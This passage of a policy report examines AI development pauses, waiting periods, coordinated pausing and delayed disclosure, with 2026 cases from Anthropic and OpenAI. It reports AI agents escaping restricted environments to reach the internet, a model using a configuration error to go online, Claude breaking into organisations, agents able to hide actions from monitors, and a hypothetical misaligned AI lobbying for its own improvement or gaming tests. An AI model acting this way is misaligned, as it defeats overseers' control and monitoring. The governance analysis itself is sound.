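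Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video startup Argil, objects to giving an agency power over the wait. According to Freedom Bunker, he argues that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who could stop it. The AI Futures Project worries that a hostile government could use rules that depend on an assessor's judgement to punish one company. It considers numerical limits that apply to every developer harder to abuse. A fixed 90-day wait would share that advantage, unless the agency had an open-ended power to extend it. Congress could reduce the risk of abuse by setting a maximum wait, or by requiring any extension to cover all models at the same level of capability.

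### How much a wait delays the next model

A 14-day wait delays the next model by less than 14 days, because researchers can keep working with the previous model in the meantime. The arithmetic below is this report's own, not Anthropic's, METR's or the AI Futures Project's.

Suppose a new model finishes training, and the remaining work on its successor would take *L* days with the previous model's help. If research is *s* times as fast with the new model's help, the work takes *L*/*s* days without a waiting period.

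Now add a wait of *w* days. Researchers spend those days working at the old speed and complete *w* days' worth of the job. They do the remaining *L* − *w* at the new speed, so the total time is *w* + (*L* − *w*)/*s*. Subtracting *L*/*s* gives the delay:

*w*(1 − 1/*s*)

For example, if 120 days of work remain at the current pace and a new model doubles the speed of research, the work takes 60 days without a wait, 67 days with a 14-day wait and 105 days with a 90-day wait. The two waits delay completion by 7 and 45 days, half their length.

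| Speed with the new model (*s*) | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 2.8 days | 18 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 12.6 days | 81 days |

METR's factor of two is the wrong value for *s*, which is the gain from one model to the next. METR compared the pace of progress in October 2026 with the average pace over a period that ended a year earlier, and Anthropic trained several models in between. If three models had contributed equally to a doubling, each would have made research about 1.26 times as fast. METR also attributes part of the acceleration to causes other than AI, and it measured how fast the models' test scores rose rather than how fast researchers work. The row for 1.25 is therefore probably closer to the present situation, and the row for 2 shows what might happen if each model sped up research by more than it does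 now.

The formula also assumes that the work takes longer than the wait, which may no longer be true for the longer waiting periods. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models in July, August to September, and September to October, so they were a month or two apart. With a 90-day wait, one or two newer models would typically be finished before researchers could use the first, so researchers would always be working with a somewhat outdated model.

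METR's figure allows a rough estimate of how much a waiting period would slow research. This estimate assumes that better AI tools caused the entire doubling, and that the pace of progress rose at a steady percentage rate from October 2025 to October 2026. A rule that bars tools less than 90 days old would then return research to its pace 90 days earlier. In the table below, 1 is the pace before the acceleration began.

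| Wait | Pace of progress | Most rounds of the loop in a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | No fixed limit |
| 14 days | 1.95 | 26 |
| 90 days | 1.69 | 4 |
| Nine months | 1.19 | 1 |

The immediate effect would be smaller than this if METR is right that AI accounts for only about 80 percent of the acceleration. The effect would grow over time, because slower research this year would leave researchers with weaker tools next year.

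The last column counts how many times in a year one model could help to build the next. A model can't start helping until its wait is over, so four rounds with a 90-day wait take at least 360 days, however fast the models are. Amodei compares a waiting period to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away, and the two are alike in that the wait limits how quickly one round can follow another. This limit has little effect while developers take a month or more to produce a model, but it would have a large effect if AI could otherwise design and train a successor in a week. Even then, a 14-day wait would allow 26 rounds a year, which would leave people little time to understand each model before the next.

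The AI Futures Project used its own forecasting model to compare the nine-month rule with a limit on the share of computing power that companies may spend on research. The rule allowed faster progress than the limit at lower levels of capability and slower progress at higher ones. The formula gives a similar result, since the delay is a fifth of the wait when *s* is 1.25 and nine-tenths of it when *s* is 10. This agreement only weakly supports either calculation, because both assume that more capable models will speed up research.

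A waiting period therefore has its largest effect when self-improvement is fast, which is when most people would want one. The AI Futures Project points out that sceptics of rapid self-improvement should find the rule easier to accept, because if new models barely speed up research, waiting to use them delays it very little.

### Who decides what counts as safety work

Anthropic has good reasons to exempt safety and security work. The new model may be the best available tool for finding security holes or monitoring other AI systems, and the public gains nothing if safety researchers have to use a worse one.

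The difficulty is that many tasks serve both safety and capability development. If a new model finds out why its predecessor sometimes ignores instructions, researchers can make the next model easier to control, but that model will also be more useful to customers and better at research. A program that finds mistakes in training code could prevent a dangerous fault and also save three weeks of computing.

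Under Anthropic's wording, whether research is exempt depends on what it is "aimed at", and Anthropic's own staff decide that. The exemption could expand even if they are honest, because a team with a much better tool and facing a 14-day ban will naturally notice the safety benefits of work it had already planned.

An outside regulator might also struggle to separate safety research from capability research. The AI Futures Project expects officials to find this very difficult, because companies know more about their own work and most projects mix the two. It proposes making companies publish the results and most of the code from the research they count as safety work. A company that used the exemption to make its models more capable would then pay the full cost and share the benefit with all its competitors.

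The group designed this remedy for a rule requiring companies to spend a minimum share of their computing power on safety, but it would also suit a waiting period. Its main weakness is that researchers might avoid testing their ideas on the company's real systems, since publication would reveal how those systems work, and this could make the safety research less useful. To limit this, the group would let companies keep some code secret, such as code that reveals a model's architecture, and would have auditors rule on requests to withhold more. It would also start with a requirement of about 5 percent of computing power, so that little would be lost if companies spent all of it on capability.

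The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring from the nine-month rule, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to game. Dropping all three seems too strict, since one purpose of the wait is to give people time to study the new model. A narrower exemption could let staff test the model and use it to monitor other systems, but not to write research code or run experiments. Auditors could check what the model did more easily than what its users intended.

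Anthropic could also publish how much computing power it spends on exempt work. In September it said that it had recently devoted about 6 percent of its research computing to safety, according to reporter.gr. If exempt use of the new model stayed close to that level during a wait, the exemption would weaken the rule only slightly. If it rose to 40 percent, Anthropic might be using the two weeks to do more safety work, or it might have relabelled some of its ordinary research. Outsiders couldn't tell which from the figure alone, but they would have a reason to ask.

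### Is a 14-day wait worth having?

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks 14 days is close to worthless. He supposes that AI companies are six model generations away from losing control of AI, an assumption he considers optimistic. Six waits of 14 days come to 84 days, so the rule would postpone the loss of control by less than three months. He also objects that Amodei wants a longer wait but won't adopt one without a guarantee that competitors will do the same. In Häggström's view, a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay, whatever its rivals do.

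His figure is generous to Anthropic because he assumes no progress during the wait. If researchers keep working with the previous model, the formula gives a total delay of 42 days when each model doubles the speed of research, and about 17 days when each makes it 1.25 times as fast. Häggström likens the rule to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres per hour while driving through fog near a cliff, but on the rough estimate above, the car would slow only to about 88.

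Amodei calls the 14-day rule a "first small step" and doesn't claim that 14 days is enough. He argues that even a short delay stops a new model from being used immediately to work on the next generation. He also hopes that Anthropic's voluntary measures will be useful to others, consistent with his idea of a "race to the top".

Starting small has some independent support. Members of the AI Futures Project disagree about whether to slow development sharply now, but all favour trying moderate restrictions immediately so that governments and companies learn how to operate them. If Anthropic had judged that each of the three models it finished between July and October advanced the frontier, the rule would have applied three times in about four months, giving the company plenty of practice.

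The value of such a trial depends on what Anthropic tells other people. A regulator writing a 90-day rule would want to know which models triggered the wait, how often staff asked for exemptions, which requests were hard to decide, and how much the wait slowed research. If Anthropic publishes none of these details, Häggström's criticism will be hard to answer, because the delay is so short.

Fourteen days is also a short time to study a model, roughly half the testing time in the European code of practice. Unless someone has the power to extend the wait, the developer will start using the model for research on day 15, whatever the tests have found. The AI Futures Project, writing about slowdowns in general, argues that slowing down would probably help if a developer caught a model trying to make its successor loyal to itself. But the group says it would be better to stop using that model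 until the developer had a remedy. Its ideal system would therefore limit how much risk each company may take, as judged by outside assessors, though it admits that this would be difficult to run well.

### What rivals would gain

Anthropic's waiting period applies only to Anthropic, as Business Standard notes. Critics quickly pointed to Google, which released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google employee Logan Kilpatrick had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement.

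On the rough estimate above, a 14-day wait slows Anthropic by only about ten days of progress a year, or under 3 percent. A 90-day wait would slow it by about two months a year, or 16 percent. Amodei described the six-week delay to Anthropic's next training run as "very substantial" in a race where leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. By that standard, a company that adopted the 90-day rule when its rivals didn't could lose its lead within two years or so. This explains why he adopts the short wait now and asks Congress for the long one, but not why he chose 14 days rather than, say, 30.

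A US law would bind all American companies equally but leave Chinese companies free to continue. Amodei says that US companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese developers. The AI Futures Project puts the lead at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if US development stopped completely, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models and methods. It also says that US companies cannot yet protect their models from a determined foreign government, so racing ahead might just give China more capable models to steal.

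If China did come close to overtaking, the group says, the United States could speed up again. A waiting period would make this unusually easy. Companies under a nine-month rule would already have newer models, which they could sell to customers but not use for research on their successors. If the government lifted the rule, companies could use them all for that research the same day. This quick recovery should make the rule easier to accept, but lifting it would also cause a sudden acceleration when both countries felt under threat.

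## Pauses promised in advance, and whether they were kept

A waiting period applies even if no one has found a problem with a model, while a conditional pause needs a trigger, such as a failed safety test. AI developers have promised conditional pauses since 2023. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work, but mostly without a written rule requiring it.

### What the promise has to contain

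Suppose a developer publishes the following rule. If an outside tester finds that a model can break into a well-defended computer network in at least three of ten attempts, the developer will stop training it within 24 hours. Training will resume once the same tester confirms that new safeguards work. Only the board may waive the rule, and it must publish its reasons.

| Part | In this example | A weak version |
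|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The model can break into a well-defended network | The model becomes "too dangerous" |
| Measurement | Three successes in ten attempts, counted by an outside tester | The developer's own impression |
| Action | Training stops within 24 hours | The developer "takes appropriate steps" |
| Length | Until the tester is satisfied | "Temporarily" |
| Condition for restart | The tester confirms that the safeguards work | The developer feels ready |
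| Waiver | The board, with published reasons | Anyone, without telling the public |

Even the stronger version has a hole, because the developer could go on using the model internally while its training was on hold.

Most of what AI executives have promised does not include a measurable trigger for pausing. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He names no test result that would change the company's beliefs. Zvi sees no explanation of why Anthropic would notice that it had reached that point, or why it would then stop. The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning* quotes Altman saying in August that OpenAI had always said it would act if it "felt" that capabilities were outstripping safety. On 30 November, OpenAI added that it would rather never build superintelligence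 than lose control of it. Tech Trenches points out that this statement includes no numerical threshold or enforcement body.

OpenAI has written a far more precise rule for a narrower problem. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that inspect a model's activity at every token (a short piece of text) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which look for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to get round safeguards. If the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the report is a false alarm.

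The rule covers all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and all evaluations in which a model at or above the level of OpenAI's Sol can use tools. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it covers. The rule's best feature is that it requires a pause when there is doubt. But the pause applies to one activity rather than the whole programme, and the published description does not specify the conditions for restarting.

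### Coordinated pausing, from a failed test to a restart

A developer that pauses alone may find that a rival's model soon has the same dangerous capability. In 2023 two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed a way for one failed test to stop several developers. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, divide the process into five steps, shown here with three imaginary developers:

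1. An evaluator tests developer A's new frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone develop a biological weapon. The model fails if it has the capability.
2. A stops training the model and does not release it. It does the same with similar models, restricts customers' access to similar ones already on sale, and holds back related research.
3. A, an auditor or a regulator notifies developers B and C, which pause work on their own similar models.
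4. A isolates the model, protects it against theft, finds out why it failed and tries to make it safer. B and C take corresponding precautions where they need to.
5. The developers resume once their models reach a safety threshold.

The threshold for restarting might be stricter than the one that started the pause. If three successes in ten attempts trigger a pause and a drop to two ends it, a developer could restart after a lucky round of testing. Alaga and Schuett suggest that the model may have to pass a harder and more varied set of tests.

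Restricting access to models already on sale is the most drastic part of the scheme. It is impossible for open-weight models, so participants would have to agree not to publish the parameters of frontier models. Developers would also need to plan for interruptions, for example by having other projects ready for the idle computers and not promising customers a release date.

The paper acknowledges two large gaps. It does not say how dangerous a capability must be to trigger a pause, or how to decide which models are "similar". For example, if developer A's model has learned about viruses from scientific papers that developer B removed from its training data, B would have a decent argument for not pausing.

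The danger threshold has to be high because, under a shared pause, one developer's false alarm stops all of them. Suppose five developers each test six models a year, and each test has a 2 percent chance of wrongly failing a harmless model. With 30 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45 percent. Cutting the error rate to 0.2 percent lowers this to about 6 percent. Sharing results also helps, because one developer's test may catch a danger that another's misses. If three developers have models with the same dangerous capability and each test has a 60 percent chance of finding it, at least one test will find it about 94 percent of the time. But that assumes the tests are independent, and developers that use the same methods will tend to miss the same things.

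### Voluntary, contractual and legal versions

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who has power over the developers.

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who enforces the pause | Who permits a restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers, outsiders or both | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together |
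| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all developers | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | An outside auditor | A regulator | The regulator, advised by the auditor |

Voluntary pausing requires developers to publish their test results before release so that other researchers can object. It is the easiest version to start, but the authors like it least because a developer could choose tests that its models would pass.

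A contract adds a penalty for breaking a promised pause, but courts often won't force a company to keep its promise if it can pay damages instead. If a new model would earn $1 billion a month and the penalty for releasing it during a pause is $500 million, the developer recovers the penalty in about two weeks. One proposal is therefore to tie penalties to revenue. Rivals that contract directly with each other may also breach competition law, which they might avoid by each signing a separate contract with a third party.

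"Coordinated Pausing" argues that a mutual auditor comes closest to being both useful and achievable. In 2023 it identified only one organisation that could do the job, ARC Evals, now METR. METR has since examined both Anthropic and OpenAI from the inside, so part of this version exists. But METR lacks the power to order a pause, and developers may be reluctant to give that power to an organisation that has to make subjective judgements about products worth billions of dollars.

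In the long run, Alaga and Schuett want a law, because only a government can compel every developer and answer to voters for the decision. The law's effect would still depend heavily on what triggers a pause. According to Tech Trenches, a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked in October. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Six weeks later, Amodei's essay proposed much broader powers. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that an agency would set capability thresholds and could block the training or use of models that crossed them without matching improvements in safety. The essay gives no values for the thresholds.

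Developers could also abuse a shared trigger. A leading developer could report a false danger to stop its rivals, and a trailing one could do so to catch up. Alaga and Schuett would discourage this with transparent tests and protection for whistleblowers, since several teams would have to take part in the deception. They also warn that developers could keep improving their training methods during a pause and then make a sudden leap when it ended. This risk is especially high if the pause stops only large training runs.

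### If an AI argues for its own improvement

An online essay, *Proposal: labs should precommit to pausing if an AI argues for itself to be improved*, suggests a much narrower trigger. The essay warns that a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its developer intended, might persuade the developer to give it more computing power. People would then be helping the AI instead of trying to stop it.

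Under the proposal, a developer makes a well-publicized promise to pause work, for perhaps four months, on any AI agent that tries to persuade the developer to make it more capable. A chatbot that argues for its own improvement at a user's request would not trigger the pause. During the pause, the developer cuts the system off from the internet, stops it from running code and tests it for signs of deception. If no good test for deception exists yet, the developer uses the pause to develop one.

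The author most likes that the promise might work without a pause ever taking place. An AI that knew about the promise would expect an audit if it argued for its own improvement, so it would have a reason not to.

If this deterrent keeps a misaligned AI quiet, the AI is still misaligned and the developer has lost a warning sign. The AI could also achieve its goals by being useful, since developers readily expand systems that earn money. The author accepts that a deceptive system might do this, but thinks persuasion would make rapid expansion somewhat more likely.

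The proposal is now out of date in two respects. It assumes that the leading developer will probably be more than four months ahead, whereas Amodei now says that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. AI agents also now do a good deal of AI research. An agent assigned to suggest better training methods argues for more capable models as part of its ordinary work, so the developer would have to distinguish that work from improper lobbying. A workable trigger might cover only lobbying that falls outside the agent's assigned task or that the agent tries to hide.

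### A pledge by researchers

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a pause promised by researchers rather than by their companies. Each researcher would promise to stop working on AI capabilities for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees at every frontier developer made the same promise. During the pause, they could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. The paper leaves both numbers open and proposes first surveying researchers to find out what they might accept.

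A website would keep the signatories' names secret until the condition was met, but would publish a count for each company under a label such as "Org A". Someone willing to stop only if others did too could therefore sign without immediately risking their job. The proposal is modeled on the moratorium on mirror life, in which biologists who could not rule out a catastrophe agreed to give up a line of research they had pioneered.

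Requiring *N* signatures at every company protects each one from falling behind the others, but it also means that too few signatures at one company would block the pause. Suppose *N* is 50 and three developers have 27, 98 and 125 signatories. The pause would not begin, even though 250 people had signed, because the first developer has fewer than 50. The author's provisional list has seven developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, whose staff might face government scrutiny as well as dismissal. In the United States, foreign researchers on H-1B visas who lost their jobs would have 60 days to find another sponsor.

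The author also has no safe way to check that signatories work where they say they do, because an email to a company address could alert the employer. A commenter suggested that progress may depend more on computing power and data than on researchers. The author replied that companies still need their researchers, but that a walkout may not have a major effect for much longer. A walkout would slow development less as AI agents take over more research.

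The pledge might be useful even if it never took effect. More than 1,300 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, but signing did not commit them to stop work. Legislators could learn much more about how worried the staff are from a public count of people prepared to stop. A low count would also be informative, though it might reflect fear of employers more than confidence in AI.

### What happened to Anthropic's pledge

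Anthropic made the best-known promise of a conditional pause. In September 2023 it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied its safety measures to the capabilities of its models. The company committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outstripped its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. The pause would last until the safeguards caught up. The trigger did not depend on what rivals were doing. The board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors.

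Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The policy relies instead on published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

Anthropic reasoned that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The developer that waits alone in the game described earlier is in the same position.

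Chris Painter of METR told *TIME* he was worried that losing the clear threshold could let danger rise gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. A company that publishes a worrying report every few months may find each one only slightly worse than the last.

Making a pause depend on having a lead creates a further problem. If two developers adopt the same clause and neither has a significant lead, neither has to pause, even if both have dangerous models. The clause requires a pause only when one developer is well ahead, which Amodei says is rare among US companies.

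In Anthropic's defence, withdrawing a promise openly may be better than breaking it under pressure. A policy the company would not have followed offered outsiders little protection. But the old wording gave staff and critics a standard to hold the company to, and Anthropic could have kept that wording while adding a narrow exception that required a public explanation.

The change also shows how little legal force such policies have. Zvi notes that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and objects that the company has one document for the law and another "for real". If the stricter promises are only in the voluntary document, the company may be able to drop them without legal consequence.

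### When a rival's release loosens the rules

Version 3.0 was not the first safety policy to depend on what competitors did. Clauses of this kind had appeared by 2024, and their wording varies a good deal:

- A 2024 version of Anthropic's policy said that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.
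- OpenAI's 2025 framework, mentioned earlier, attaches conditions to its right to adjust. The company must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's.
- Google DeepMind's 2025 framework said that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones.
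- Meta's 2025 framework had no clause of this type, but it measured danger by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Once a rival's model makes the same attack possible, Meta's model no longer does so uniquely.

OpenAI's version of the clause is the strictest as written, because outsiders would at least learn that the company had used it. Google DeepMind's version is the loosest.

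All four rest on the argument that if criminals can already get dangerous help from one model, a second adds less danger than the first did. That is often true, but it assumes the first model will remain available. A government might withdraw one dangerous model from sale, as the US administration did with Claude Fable 5, and would find this harder if three competitors had already relaxed their standards in response. Developers also have an incentive to underrate a rival's safeguards. A clause that let them relax their standards only after an independent body had confirmed the comparison would reduce this risk.

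### The pauses of 2026

The five cases below are the main pauses by the two companies that year.

| Pause | Did a written rule require it? | What stopped | What continued | How long | Who decided on restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Partly | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, and some research with tools | Smaller training runs and tests | Two weeks, but until 28 August for the largest run | OpenAI |
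| OpenAI, September | Not the wider pause | Training and internal use of its most capable models | Security tests using AI agents | 11 days | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI cited none | The release planned for October | Work on the same base model, OpenAI hoped | Release cancelled | No restart |
| Anthropic, summer | Anthropic cited none | Outside cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Other training | Several weeks | Anthropic |
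| Anthropic, November | Anthropic cited none | Pretraining of the next frontier model | Smaller research runs and sales | At least six weeks, until January | Anthropic |

OpenAI's August pause has the clearest link to an earlier promise. The company's policy on catastrophic risks, the Preparedness Framework, has a "Critical" level for cyber capabilities. *OpenAI又宣布“暂缓前沿模型训练”？* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service 财联社, explains that a model reaches this level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. The framework's 2025 version required OpenAI to halt further development at this level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

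On 7 August OpenAI said that Astra might have reached the Critical level, and paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls. On 18 August it announced the two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which 财联社 reckons began at least two weeks earlier. OpenAI also gave the attack on Hugging Face as a reason for the pause, though the framework had no specific trigger for such an attack. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August and confirmed on 1 September that Astra was at the Critical level. Two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers, but limited its full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

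Crossing the threshold led OpenAI to add safeguards but not to halt development for long. This is consistent with the framework, which allowed development to resume once OpenAI had specified the safeguards. The company therefore set the condition for resuming and judged whether it had met that condition.

The September pause began when a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI's 30-minute rule could have required it to stop that activity, but the company went further and paused work on all its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them break out of their restricted environments and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these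 flaws and resumed training on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company announced the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks later.

The pause lasted only eleven days, but it had a specific task and led to repairs. A developer that had promised a 90-day halt might have hesitated to start one over a single configuration error.

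OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra while that pause was in force. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, and that OpenAI said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. The decision concerned one product, and was prompted by the judgement of staff who had seen internal tests. It suggests that people inside a company can stop a release without a numerical threshold, at least when management listens to them.

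Anthropic paused some of its work in the summer after reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs and finding that Claude had broken into three organisations. In its 31 August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. These environments are simulated tasks in which a model learns by trial and error. Halting evaluations is an awkward remedy because a developer that stops testing a capability may not notice when a model crosses a threshold.

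The delay to Anthropic's next pretraining run is the only one of the five that was not a response to an incident or a bad test. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, quotes Amodei as saying the company wanted time to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights, the parameters a thief would need to copy a model. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, adds that Anthropic is moving more than 100 more employees to safety projects and has fixed over 18,000 internal security problems. It has also built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

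Even without the possible extension, the announced delay could be about six weeks, if the release moved from late November to early January, or 13, if it moved from 1 November to 31 January. Outsiders cannot confirm the original or the revised date. Anthropic had disclosed the delay before Amodei's essay. Tech Trenches found it in the document that the company filed for its share offering on 26 October, which said it had recently decided to delay a new base model "for more than a month".

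Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models, while continuing to update Mythos and Fable. Tech Trenches describes this as a hold on some newer models until the classifiers that detect misuse improve. An earlier hold, on Mythos, lasted from February to June, several times as long as the six-week minimum that attracted so much attention in November.

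Anthropic dropped its promise to pause when it adopted Version 3.0 in February, but it has since paused several times anyway. Because those pauses were voluntary, rivals and legislators can't rely on the company to pause again. Diario TI notes that Amodei presents the current measures, including the 14-day rule, as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

### Acting on danger or on a date

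The main advantage of a conditional pause is that it concentrates delay on dangerous models. Suppose one of the next 20 models is dangerous. A calendar rule that holds every model for 30 days causes 600 days of delay in total, but only 30 of those days apply to the dangerous model.

Another rule would hold a model for 120 days only if it fails a test. If the test catches a dangerous model 80 percent of the time and wrongly fails 5 percent of harmless ones, the expected delay is 96 days for the dangerous model and 114 days for the 19 harmless models combined. The total delay is 210 days, about a third of the total under the calendar rule, and the dangerous model is held more than three times as long on average.

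But under the conditional rule, the dangerous model has a 20 percent chance of being released without a pause. If it recognises the test and behaves well, so that detection falls to 40 percent, that chance rises to 60 percent. If the test wrongly fails more than about 22 percent of harmless models, the conditional rule causes more delay than the calendar rule.

The events of 2026 give some support to both sides. OpenAI stopped work on its most capable models within a day or so of the September incident, and a pause scheduled in advance could not have been timed to follow it. But OpenAI had to detect the incident first, and an alert rule with a 30-minute deadline does not help if no alert is raised. The Straits Times says that in October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported a weakness in OpenAI's systems that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions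 from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

Someone also has to be responsible for reading the results. In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had dissolved the central team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said specialists in each area now reported to its head of safety, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026). Spreading the work among specialists may improve the tests, but can also make it less clear who has to declare that a model has crossed a threshold.

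Redefinition is harder to guard against than a missed signal, because the people who would have to pause usually also write the rule. Anthropic changed its trigger in February through its ordinary process for revising the policy. A date is harder to reinterpret, because everyone can see whether 30 days have passed, while a company can argue for weeks about whether a capability is "significant".

The two designs work better together than either does alone. In the example above, a ten-day wait for all 20 models would add 200 days to the conditional rule's 210, for a total of 410, still well below 600. Every dangerous model would then face some delay, and an outside tester would have ten days to find a reason to extend it. Outside testers' experience has shown that ten days is too short for many tests, so the fixed wait might have to be longer for the models that seem most capable.

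## Delaying the disclosure of dangerous capabilities

A developer can hold back a model while telling the public what it can do, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019. It can also keep the capability itself secret for a time, as Anthropic did in November 2026 after unreleased Claude models found a new theoretical attack on a type of encryption. A developer could also sell a model while hiding a dangerous capability. That is the hardest choice to defend, because attackers may find the capability before anyone has warned the people at risk.

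### The case for silence and the case against

The main purpose of a disclosure blackout is to give defenders time. If a model finds a flaw in banking software, announcing it immediately alerts criminals before the banks can fix it.

Even the news that something is possible can help rivals and attackers, because it shows them where to look. At the end of March 2026, Google announced a way for a future quantum computer to break elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin among other things, with fewer computing resources. *The Proof They Couldn't Publish*, by extrasmall0, explains that Google kept the design secret and published a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that somebody has a solution without revealing it. EtherWorld's *Researchers Crack Google's Hidden Shor Optimization* reports that others soon rediscovered the hidden method. If the report is right, Google's secrecy delayed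 others only briefly.

Delaying disclosure keeps a capability secret only until somebody else discovers it. If the chance of that is 1 percent a week, a 13-week blackout has a 12 percent chance of failing before it is due to end. At 5 percent a week, the chance is 49 percent. Because the leading developers are at nearly the same level, long blackouts are risky for any capability that comes with general progress in AI.

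The argument against delaying disclosure is that people can't prepare for a danger they haven't heard of. Investors may misjudge the company, and regulators may write rules for outdated models. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) points out that governments used to learn of a powerful new model from the company's blog post, and warns that such surprises could lead to badly judged clampdowns.

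A developer can disclose a dangerous capability to some people before others. In September 2025 Anthropic detected Chinese state-sponsored hackers using Claude to attack about 30 organisations. It notified the victims and worked with the authorities during a ten-day investigation, then told the public in November, according to SFist's *Anthropic Says Its AI Chatbot Was Used By Chinese Hackers* (2025).

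### Project Zero's 90 days

Security researchers faced this trade-off long before AI developers did, and many of them follow a fixed schedule. The best-known one comes from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products. The policy page of Google Project Zero (2019) sets out the steps:

1. The team sends a detailed private report to the vendor, the company or open-source project responsible for the software.
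2. The vendor has 90 days to give users a fix.
3. If it meets the deadline, Project Zero publishes the technical details 30 days after the fix, so that users have time to install it.
4. If it misses the deadline, Project Zero publishes the details on day 90 anyway.

For example, Google Project Zero's public list of cases, *Reporting Transparency*, includes a macOS flaw that the team reported to Apple on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027. If Apple released a fix on 15 December, Project Zero would publish the details on 14 January. If Apple released one on 20 January, the details would follow on 19 February. Without a fix by the deadline, Project Zero would publish them on 28 January.

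Project Zero can extend its disclosure deadline by 14 days if a vendor is about to release a fix, and it shortens the deadline to seven days if attackers are already using the flaw.

Without a deadline, a vendor has little reason to hurry, since a repair takes engineers away from new features and customers bear most of the risk of delay. The threat of publication makes delay risky for the vendor too. But Project Zero has to set the date beforehand because of the problem Kydland and Prescott described. On day 89, a vendor can truthfully argue that publication would endanger its customers.

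In 2015 Google published a flaw before Microsoft had patched it, and Microsoft accused Google of wanting a "gotcha", according to Tech Brew's *Anthropic loosens the lid on Mythos*. Microsoft's customers were briefly worse off, but other vendors learned that Google would enforce its disclosure deadline. According to Google's Project Zero team, vendors took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it reported in 2021, down from about 80 in 2018. The deadline may not explain the whole improvement, because vendors were also getting better at releasing updates.

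Since July 2025, Project Zero has published an early notice within about a week of reporting each flaw. The notice gives the vendor, the product and the deadline, but doesn't describe the flaw. Willis (2025) explained that a fix often has to pass from the company that wrote a component to others that build it into their products. Users are safe only once they have installed the final update.

The notice may also help attackers. woodruffw (2025), in *Policy and Disclosure*, objected that in 90 days a small, stable project may make fewer than ten changes that could affect security. Attackers who know that one of those changes fixes a flaw can probably tell which one, then race to exploit the flaw before people update.

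### Capabilities without a patch

Project Zero's schedule allows about three months for a fix. That is enough for most software bugs, but many dangerous capabilities exploit weaknesses that take far longer to repair.

| What a model can do | Who can repair the weakness | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
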